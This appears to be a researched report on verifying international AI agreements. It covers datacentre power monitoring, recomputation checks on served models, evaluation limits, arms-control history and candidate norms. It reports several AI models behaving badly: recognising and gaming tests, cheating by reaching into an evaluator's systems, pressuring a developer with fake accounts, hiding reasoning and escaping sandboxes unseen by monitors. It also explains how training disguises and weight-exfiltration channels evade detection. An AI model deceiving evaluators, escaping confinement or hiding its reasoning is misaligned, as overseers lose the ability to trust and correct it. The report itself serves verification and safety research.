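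Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated power readings. Their program looks for a repeating cycle and tracks that cycle even if its speed drifts. When the training was not disguised, the program found at least 96 per cent of training runs within five minutes, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the stretches in which the data centre was mainly running inference. Two readings a second were enough.

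They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Most failed, but the best disguise concealed training in 73 per cent of five-minute stretches. Over a full day, with the alarm set so that only about one innocent data centre in a thousand would trigger it, the program still caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the others. A small language model trained with this disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

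No one has repeated the test on a real data centre, partly because companies keep detailed power measurements private. Operators could also remove the signal for ordinary engineering reasons, since the power swings strain electrical equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software on a large training cluster completely removed the pulses. If a battery does the smoothing, inspectors can place a meter between it and the chips, but that doesn't help if the smoothing happens on the chips themselves. A flat power reading is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training.

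The limit on hidden computing is even harder to extend to a whole site. An operator can spread declared work over thousands of chips in whatever way best hides undeclared work, and Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for that case. Cooling adds to the uncertainty. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), which is mainly about finding hidden sites, puts the power used for cooling at 30 to 110 per cent of what the servers use. Inspectors would want to measure cooling separately, since a small error in that figure could hide a lot of computing.

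### What sensors add to other evidence

Sensors would be most useful at data centres whose operators have promised not to train models. Any sustained sign of training there would be suspicious, and inspectors could respond by repeating the work the operator had declared for those hours. The same signal is much less informative at a site where training is allowed below a cap, because permitted and forbidden runs can have the same rhythm and the energy total is too imprecise to separate them. Negotiators could make inspection easier by confining permitted training to a few sites with closer supervision.

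Power readings can also help when an operator splits one run across several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that the power use of data centres working on the same run rises and falls together, even if they draw from different parts of the grid. If two sites were declared to be doing unrelated work but showed this pattern for days, inspectors would have grounds to ask for both sites' records.

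A power reading can expose a training run that is missing from the records, but only the records can show which model the chips trained and whether the run obeyed the rules. With both checks in place, a cheat would need false records that pass re-execution and match the power readings for the same hours. Nobody has yet tested how much harder that is than defeating either check alone.

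## Checking models in use

A cap on training still lets operators run the models they already have, and much of the harm that governments fear would come from how people use those models. Rules about use therefore need separate evidence. The table lists four claims that a state or company might have to prove and rates how far inspectors could confirm each one in December 2026 if the operator were trying to deceive them.

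| Claim | Evidence inspectors need | How far they can get it |
|---|---|---|
| These chips only run models and never train them | Power or network measurements, and repeats of some declared work | Partly: good results on single chips and in simulation, none at a large site |
| The model in service is the one evaluators tested | A hash of the tested weights, and recomputed answers | Mostly, if a trusted facility can hold a copy of the model |
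| The model passed agreed tests before release | Results from evaluators both sides trust | Poorly: the tests exist, but a pass proves little |
| Nobody uses the model for a forbidden purpose | The content of requests and answers | Hardly at all between rival states |

### Chips that only run models

The cheapest source of evidence is a power meter, which detected most hidden training within a day in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also allow limits on the speed of the links between chips. Slow links would hold back training more than inference, because chips constantly exchange updates to the weights during training but usually send each other much less during inference.

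Reinforcement learning makes the claim that a site only runs models less reassuring, even when it is true. Generating the model's attempts at a task takes up most of the training time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training. An operator could generate these attempts at a site that only runs models, then send them to a smaller cluster elsewhere to update the weights. Inspectors at the larger site would correctly find only inference, even though the site was doing most of the work of training.

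The arrangement would leave a trace, because the method assumes that the attempts come from the current version of the model. New weights would therefore have to reach the larger site often, and a gateway could record them arriving. Distillation is harder to detect, because a model can produce training data for another for months without changing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

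If states don't trust the monitoring, Barnett sees two fallbacks. They could give each other full visibility into what their chips are doing, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they're off. Switching them off would be far easier to check but would end the economic benefits of the models already in service.

### Which model produced an answer

An operator can show evaluators one model and serve another. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model is behind an online service, lists substitutes that need less computing power and that customers would struggle to notice. They include a smaller model, the same model with less precise numbers, and a stored answer to a similar question. A state bound by a treaty might instead serve a more capable model than the one it submitted for testing.

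To check whether a different model has been substituted for the one evaluators tested, inspectors start with a hash of the tested model's weights. A trusted facility then uses those weights to recompute a sample of recorded answers. Small rounding differences make the answers harder to compare, because a tiny change in one score can change a word, and every later word depends on it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same input, even though the software always chose the most likely next token.

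Their own method uses the way a language model picks words. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. An inspector who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers, so an honest answer should differ from the inspector's only because of rounding.

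1. The operator commits to a seed in advance, so that it cannot search for one that fits a false answer. It then records each question and answer.
2. The trusted facility feeds the question and the answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again.
3. For each token, the facility calculates

 margin = highest total − total of the token the operator returned.

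4. It averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

Suppose "large" has a total of 5.31 and "big" has 5.30. If the operator returned "big", the margin is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the operator returned a word with a total of 3.10, the margin is 2.21, and it is more likely that the operator used a different model or different settings.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the operator was honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When the operator had cut the model's weights to four bits each, the method distinguished the altered model from the honest one within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one model,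 the basic method could reliably detect the smallest changes when both sides used the same hardware, but not when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. The researchers did not test light retraining, which a state hiding an untested model might well use.

An inspector who repeats such checks for years must also avoid false accusations. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that only 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of the tokens returned by honest servers were mismatched, but 41 to 87 per cent of whole answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm for every mismatch would therefore be useless.

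They keep a running score instead. It starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + stake × (event − honest rate).

The event is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a suspiciously wide margin, and 0 otherwise. If honest answers contain such a mismatch 5 per cent of the time and the stake is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.75 and a clean one by 0.75. Four suspicious answers in a row would take the score past 200, the level that triggers the alarm. The full method averages seven such scores, one for each definition of a wide margin. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, as long as the questions, model and equipment stay like those used to measure the honest rate.

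Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed this monitor to catch someone smuggling out a model's weights by hiding them in its choice of words, a leak that Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues had studied in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). On four models, it caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied. The monitor always caught this attacker on one model at 0.026 bits per token, but never did within 250 answers on another, even at 0.030 bits. At 0.030 bits per token, the 200,000-chip site in the gateway example would need about eight days to leak a one-terabyte model, instead of under three.

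Inspectors would not need such statistics if they could recompute a model's outputs exactly from the operator's records of its hardware and software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, wrote software that reproduces every rounding step of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. An inspector would therefore not need the same chips as the operator, which matters if export rules prevent one side from buying them. The operator would have to avoid a few older routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. *Vosti* (2026) instead describes a serving system designed to give identical results however it groups requests.

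Cryptographic proofs could show that an answer is consistent with a particular model without giving the inspector the model's weights. Earlier proofs were too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports cutting proof times from minutes to milliseconds by using weaker checks that need much less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation for models with up to 70 billion weights. However, its proof covers a standardised replay and does not establish that the original calculation took place.

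All these methods check only the answers that reach the inspector. An operator could serve the approved model to the public and an untested one to its own staff. Inspectors therefore need to choose their samples from a complete record of the site's traffic, which only the gateway or something like it can provide.

A mismatch may also be innocent. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

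### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Once inspectors know which model is in service, they can assess whether it is safe to use. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it on a large scale. Recomputation can confirm that the model gave the recorded answers in the test, but not that those answers reflect everything it can do.

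Laboratories in rival countries can separately measure a uranium sample's enrichment and agree within a known margin, but a model's behaviour may change when it recognises a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

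A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. In its own audit, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found these signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

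A security incident in July 2026 led to a dispute over the same problem. During an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Rival governments would have even more trouble agreeing on what such a result meant.

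Results also depend on how hard the testers try. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's search for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round a model's safety rules. Testers took minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, but they could still get past the protections of every system they tried. Had they stopped after an hour, they could have missed the later model's jailbreak and approved the model. An agreement would have to specify the hours, staff, tools and computing power for each test, and its parties would have to revise these requirements as people found better methods of attack.

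Models can also cheat in tests of ability and so appear more capable than they are. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In one hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to notice such behaviour, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)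 conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A failed test is better evidence than a passed one. If a model gives a novice working instructions for making a pathogen, it clearly has that ability, but a refusal may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated. A treaty could let a failure trigger restrictions without letting a pass exempt anyone from the other checks.

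Testers also need access before a model is released. By December 2025, AISI had tested leading models for two years, but companies could choose whether to give it access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access, though it had given access to similar American organisations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). It was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI. AISI was able to test Mythos 5.2 before its release.

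Companies use models internally before releasing them, and Amodo suggests verifying that models used internally have passed agreed tests. Testing would then have to be finished before substantial internal use begins, and inspectors would need access to the company's own servers to enforce this deadline.

### What people use a model for

A forbidden use may look exactly like a permitted one from outside the data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers on all user prompts, model outputs and tool use to detect banned research. Since inference needs relatively few chips, this would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually all the clusters that could run a capable model.

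Companies can already screen their customers' requests, but a government is unlikely to let a rival's software read its military traffic. Even if it did, the text of a request might not reveal its purpose, since either a farmer or an army could ask for help improving a small drone's flight control.

An operator could also tell the model to keep incriminating material out of its written reasoning. AISI found that newer models were better at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Monitoring only a model's actions has limits too. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor watched what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than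 15 per cent for earlier models. 凤凰网 reports that the model, which had its safeguards off, refused in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about one run in six. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

### Where monitoring ends

All these checks need an operator who keeps records and a site that inspectors can visit. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on a few chips, remove its safeguards and keep no records.

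The gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones therefore determines how long a control on the leading models can work. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the gap was about three months on 3 December 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. If an agreement restricted the use of a dangerous new closed model but allowed the release of weights, people could expect to download a similar model within about three to seven months. That could be enough time to repair critical software, but too little to build defences that need new factories or laws.

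These are averages, and a particular dangerous skill could spread earlier or later than average. The gap would probably also shrink if an agreement froze the leading models and let others catch up. The best downloadable model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese, and the best downloadable American model was about six months behind the leaders. If only Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the gap would grow by about three months. A longer delay would require limits on publication in both countries, and people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

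Small models are beyond inspection because they fit on an ordinary laptop. A model with 8 billion weights, like two of those Karvonen and colleagues tested, takes up about 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight. An agreement could still limit the large training runs that produce the models developers distil into smaller ones.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues judge AI inside weapons to be politically the hardest kind to inspect. A drone can carry its model on a small onboard chip and work without a network connection, so neither a gateway nor a data-centre power meter would help. An inspector who examined its software might learn how it recognises targets and how to fool it, and no army would willingly reveal that to a rival. Its owner could also load different software after the inspector left. Governments may still make pledges about such weapons,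 but they would have to judge compliance mainly from intelligence and how the weapons behaved in use.

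## Verifying without exposing secrets

Inspectors need access to confirm that a state is keeping its promises, but the same access can show an enemy where to strike. An army that refuses to show a rival its drone software faces this problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main reason states keep arming when agreed limits would leave both sides better off.

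### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare, because a state could always open its territory to enough inspection to remove doubts about its compliance. In their view, states hold back because inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying. A workable agreement has to give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

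Their model shows how much access is enough. If one ignores the discount on later gains, a state has no reason to cheat when

(*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)) × value of the deal ≥ *s* × gain from success − cost of trying,

where *s* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period and *d* is the chance that inspectors notice one that has not yet succeeded. Suppose the deal is worth 10 to the state, an attempt costs 1 and *s* is 10 per cent. If success would bring a gain of 50, *d* must be at least a third. If it would bring 80, *d* must be at least two-thirds. A state that can safely grant only enough access for *d* to reach a half could make the first deal but not the second. The numbers are invented, but they show why AI is a hard case. The more decisive governments think a secret model would be, the more access they will demand.

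The amount of access a state can safely give inspectors depends on what else they could see near the thing they are inspecting. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The naval powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards without an inspection.

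Negotiators can sometimes redesign inspections to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. Before the 1987 treaty, it proposed intrusive access to a single production plant instead. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

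The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may not have caused all of that spending, since some of these rivals might have refused limits anyway. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the espionage problem matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

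### Where AI data centres fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by whether outsiders can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need to look more closely when they cannot tell the uses apart, but a close look at a widely used technology reveals more about other things. The paper covers 24 technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed category over time.

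| Military use easy to tell apart? | Breadth of use | Cases | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles |
| No | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology | Agreements in some cases, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Yes | Wide | 16 | Warships | Agreements in many cases, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
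| No | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

The second row helps explain why IAEA inspections are politically possible. A reactor can serve a bomb programme as well as a power grid, so inspectors must go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the last row, which they call the "dead zone". They suggest that states limit behaviour instead, even though violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

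Data centres do better than AI as a whole on the first test, at least for some rules. A ban on military AI would fail it, because nobody can tell from the chips whether a model will have civilian or military uses. A training cap limits only the amount of computation in a run, whoever it is for, and inspectors can partly measure that. Data centres do badly on the second test. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A training cap is therefore closest to the case of warships, where the record favours intelligence and carefully restricted visits over free access.

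A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better satellites. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about the importance of separation, governments could make an AI agreement easier by keeping large training runs and military computing in separate buildings.

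### Daley's circle

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that fear of spying and doubt about compliance feed each other. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Each side fears spying, so it restricts the data it hands over. This leaves doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand more access, and those demands revive the fear of spying.

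AI could make it faster to infer secrets from verification data. Even a series of reports stating only whether a laboratory complied might reveal how often it runs experiments, and gaps caused by breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also keep the records and use future AI systems to extract more from them. Better analysis may therefore make a state less willing to share anything.

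The mechanism is plausible, but no AI agreement exists on which to test it. The missile talks of the 1980s suggest that it can also work in reverse, since both sides became more willing to accept inspections when the inspections revealed less. Daley wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

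### What each side learns

Four kinds of design try to achieve this.

| Design | What the inspector learns | What the operator must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | That a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since | The number and timing of its records become visible |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a precise claim about secret data is true | A great deal of extra computation |
| Jointly controlled facility | The result of an agreed test on the real data | Its model and code enter a building it does not fully control |
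| Device both sides have examined | An agreed reading, such as "banned" or "permitted" | Monitoring equipment on its premises |

A hash commits the operator to one version of the record, but does not show whether that version obeys the rule. It can also leak what the record contains. If the record is just a count of chips, an inspector could hash every number up to a million and look for the match. The operator prevents this by appending a long random number to the record before hashing it.

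A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a claim is true without revealing the facts behind it. Suppose an operator wants to convince a colour-blind inspector that two balls have different colours. The inspector hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again. The operator then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the operator could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector can be confident that the colours differ without learning what they are.

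An operator could in principle prove in a similar way that secret code and data produced a hashed model in fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Shavit found such proofs too inefficient for training on this scale and instead proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

A jointly controlled facility is a small cluster, like the one for repeating training runs, that both sides guard. Only the result of an agreed test leaves it, but several results together can reveal a secret. An inspector who could ask whether a run exceeded any chosen size could halve the range of possible sizes with each question, and ten questions would narrow it about a thousandfold. The two sides should therefore fix the questions in advance.

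One approach is to use devices that both sides examine, as they did with the missile sensor. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls the aim "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected state must know both what a device can collect and what it has collected. To prove this, the inspecting state may have to reveal how its sensors work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware for AI data centres that could verify claims such as how much reinforcement learning went into a model, while keeping other information private.

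These designs could break Daley's circle for declared work at declared sites. The operator reveals little, so it has less reason to restrict the evidence, and the inspector can still run a real test. For this reason, Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The evidence is still limited. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, none of which involved a hostile state.

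Hashing cannot protect secrets where there is no record to hash. If an inspector suspects that a military base hides a data centre, proofs about declared sites cannot settle the matter, and somebody has to look inside the base. Limited disclosure also cannot hide where the declared sites are. Baker considers that tolerable, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other even where their nuclear weapon bases were. No protocol can stop a government from combining the little it learns with satellite images and its own intelligence.

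### Hardware made by a rival

A jointly controlled facility is only as trustworthy as its chips. Scher and Thiergart note that any company along the supply chain, from the chip's designer to the maker of its memory, could have planted a weakness. Processors with published designs are easier to examine but far slower. Agreeing on a trusted facility could also take years of joint work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) reports that flaws that enter a chip's design before manufacture can go unnoticed once the chip is in use, and that finding them still takes a lot of manual work.

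Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. An attacker might corrupt a circuit design bought from another firm or swap one piece of silicon inside the finished package, and no software update can repair either.

Built-in security features do not remove this dependence. Nvidia's H100 proves its identity with keys fused into the chip at manufacture. Anyone who kept a copy of those keys could sign false reports, and a Chinese inspector could not rule out that an American company had kept one.

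Any of three measures could reduce the problem. Engineers could scan a finished chip and compare it with its published design, though Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. Each side could supply its own processors and watch the other's, as in the network gateway. Or the two sides could put ordinary chips in a sealed building and rely on guards, searches and the lack of any outside connection.

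The sealed building does more to protect the operator's secrets than to ensure a correct result. A rigged chip that cannot send anything out is unlikely to leak a model, but it could still report a false match. Running each test on two sets of chips, one chosen by each side, would make results harder to fake, although rounding differences would complicate the comparison.

Researchers disagree about how close this kind of verification is to being usable. *Verification for International AI Governance* made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still found that many agreements could be verified without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get round both chip features and attached devices until much more research is done. Both can be right, because suitable parts may exist long before anyone has built them into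 a system and tested it against attack.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments would still have to decide how much checking is enough, even with perfect equipment. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

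Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year, and that inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test. If one tremor was a secret test, the chance of catching it would be 6 per cent with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. If ten were secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be about 50 per cent with three visits and 81 per cent with seven. Seismologists could improve these estimates, but they could not say whether one secret test mattered or what risk was acceptable. Daley, who recounts the dispute, describes each proposed number of visits as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

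Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, adds that opponents of a ban used real technical doubts selectively. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Coe and Vaynman see domestic politics as a symptom of the fear of spying, which rules out the inspections that would satisfy hawks. That seems less convincing for the gap between three visits and seven, since spies would probably have learned little from four more visits a year.

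A comparison of 31 arms control agreements also suggests that politics matters. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the strength of each agreement's verification out of 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged only 14 points more than the rest. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range weapons, scored 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Wan and colleagues credit the high scores to political symmetry between the parties, but the 2015 Iran deal scored 49 even though it put only one side under inspection.

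Under an AI agreement, somebody would likewise have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must detect, how reliably and how soon. These requirements may change while the agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI in which growing stocks of chips let a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond.

Joint technical work can narrow such disputes before they reach negotiators. From 1976, specialists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries worked in Geneva, as the Group of Scientific Experts, on how to detect nuclear tests. They ran trials in which countries exchanged seismic records, so later arguments could start from shared measurements of what a network could detect. The verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty used the group's concepts. But the US Senate rejected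 the treaty in 1999, with opponents still calling it unverifiable, and it has never entered into force.

The first steps towards an AI equivalent are small. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss how outsiders could produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls on Chinese and American scientists to develop independent checks that keep model weights and trade secrets hidden. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests starting with exchanges on methods and joint evaluations, and only later exploring whether countries could recognise each other's results.

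The Geneva group had two decades and established arms control talks to work within. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial trials. Each trial would measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Daley would have the two sides agree beforehand which kinds of cheating to test and have independent teams repeat the work. That way, anyone who later demanded more access would need tested evidence to justify it.

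## Norms and penalties that make violations costly

Evidence that a state has cheated matters only if other governments act on it. No court can force a great power to keep an AI agreement, so the penalty for breaking one has to come from how people react, abroad and at home. A norm, which is a shared expectation about what states may do, can make that reaction more likely and easier to foresee.

### How a norm works without a court

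A norm defines what counts as a violation before anyone commits one. In 1974 India called its first nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosive". An NPT member could not have used that excuse, because the treaty treats nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices alike.

A norm also makes the reaction to a violation predictable, though not always costly. India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998 even though American law already required sanctions in response. President Clinton imposed them within two days, but the United States began to ease them within months.

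A norm strengthens the people within a country who already oppose a forbidden project. Sweden seriously considered building a nuclear bomb in the 1950s, and the women's organisation of the governing Social Democrats campaigned against it. After Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, anyone who wanted to revive the idea had to argue for breaking a treaty as well as building a weapon.

Neighbours can use a norm to reassure each other. As Robichaud explains in Asterisk, countries that joined a nuclear-weapon-free zone showed their neighbours that they were not seeking the bomb, which removed a reason for the neighbours to seek one. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the first such treaty, which dates from 1967.

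### The nuclear taboo and its critics

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in a 1999 article and the 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also held back against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam and, in 1991, Iraq. Tannenwald found that even officials who did not share the taboo discussed it as an obstacle. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to destroy the taboo because it made nuclear weapons politically difficult to use.

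Critics accept the record of nuclear non-use but doubt that a moral prohibition explains it. The political scientist T. V. Paul calls non-use a tradition that leaders keep out of prudence and concern for their reputation. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested American opinion in 2013 with invented news stories about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, close to 60 per cent of respondents said they would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it spared 20,000 American soldiers.

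The survey results suggest that public disgust would restrain a leader less than Tannenwald's account implies, especially when breaking the norm would bring a large military advantage. However, respondents face no consequences for their answers, and presidents have more to weigh. An AI norm would be at least as fragile. Robichaud points out that the nuclear taboo grew out of the suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI has caused no comparable disaster and is expected to bring large civilian benefits.

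### Candidate norms for AI

American and Chinese leaders have twice endorsed a norm on military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on something broader, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

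Two other possible norms concern developers. One is a duty to tell other governments about dangerous incidents. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, a Swedish power station detected the fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, and by September governments had negotiated a convention requiring early notice of accidents that could affect other countries. The other norm is against releasing a highly capable model without testing it.

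| Norm | What would break it | Could other states see the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | A system that can launch without a human order | Almost never before it is used |
| Humans take part in major military decisions | An operation that an AI system starts alone | Rarely, since a strike looks the same whoever ordered it |
| Notice of dangerous incidents | Hiding an incident | Often, if it harmed outsiders; hardly ever, if it stayed inside the developer's systems |
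| No release without testing | Releasing a model without an agreed test report | At once for the release, but not for poor testing or internal use |

So far, leaders have endorsed the norms whose violations are hardest to detect. A pledge on human control is still somewhat useful because it gives officers and officials a reason to refuse an autonomous system. But it leaves much undefined. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice counts as "involved", and Bessent mentioned other safeguards without describing them.

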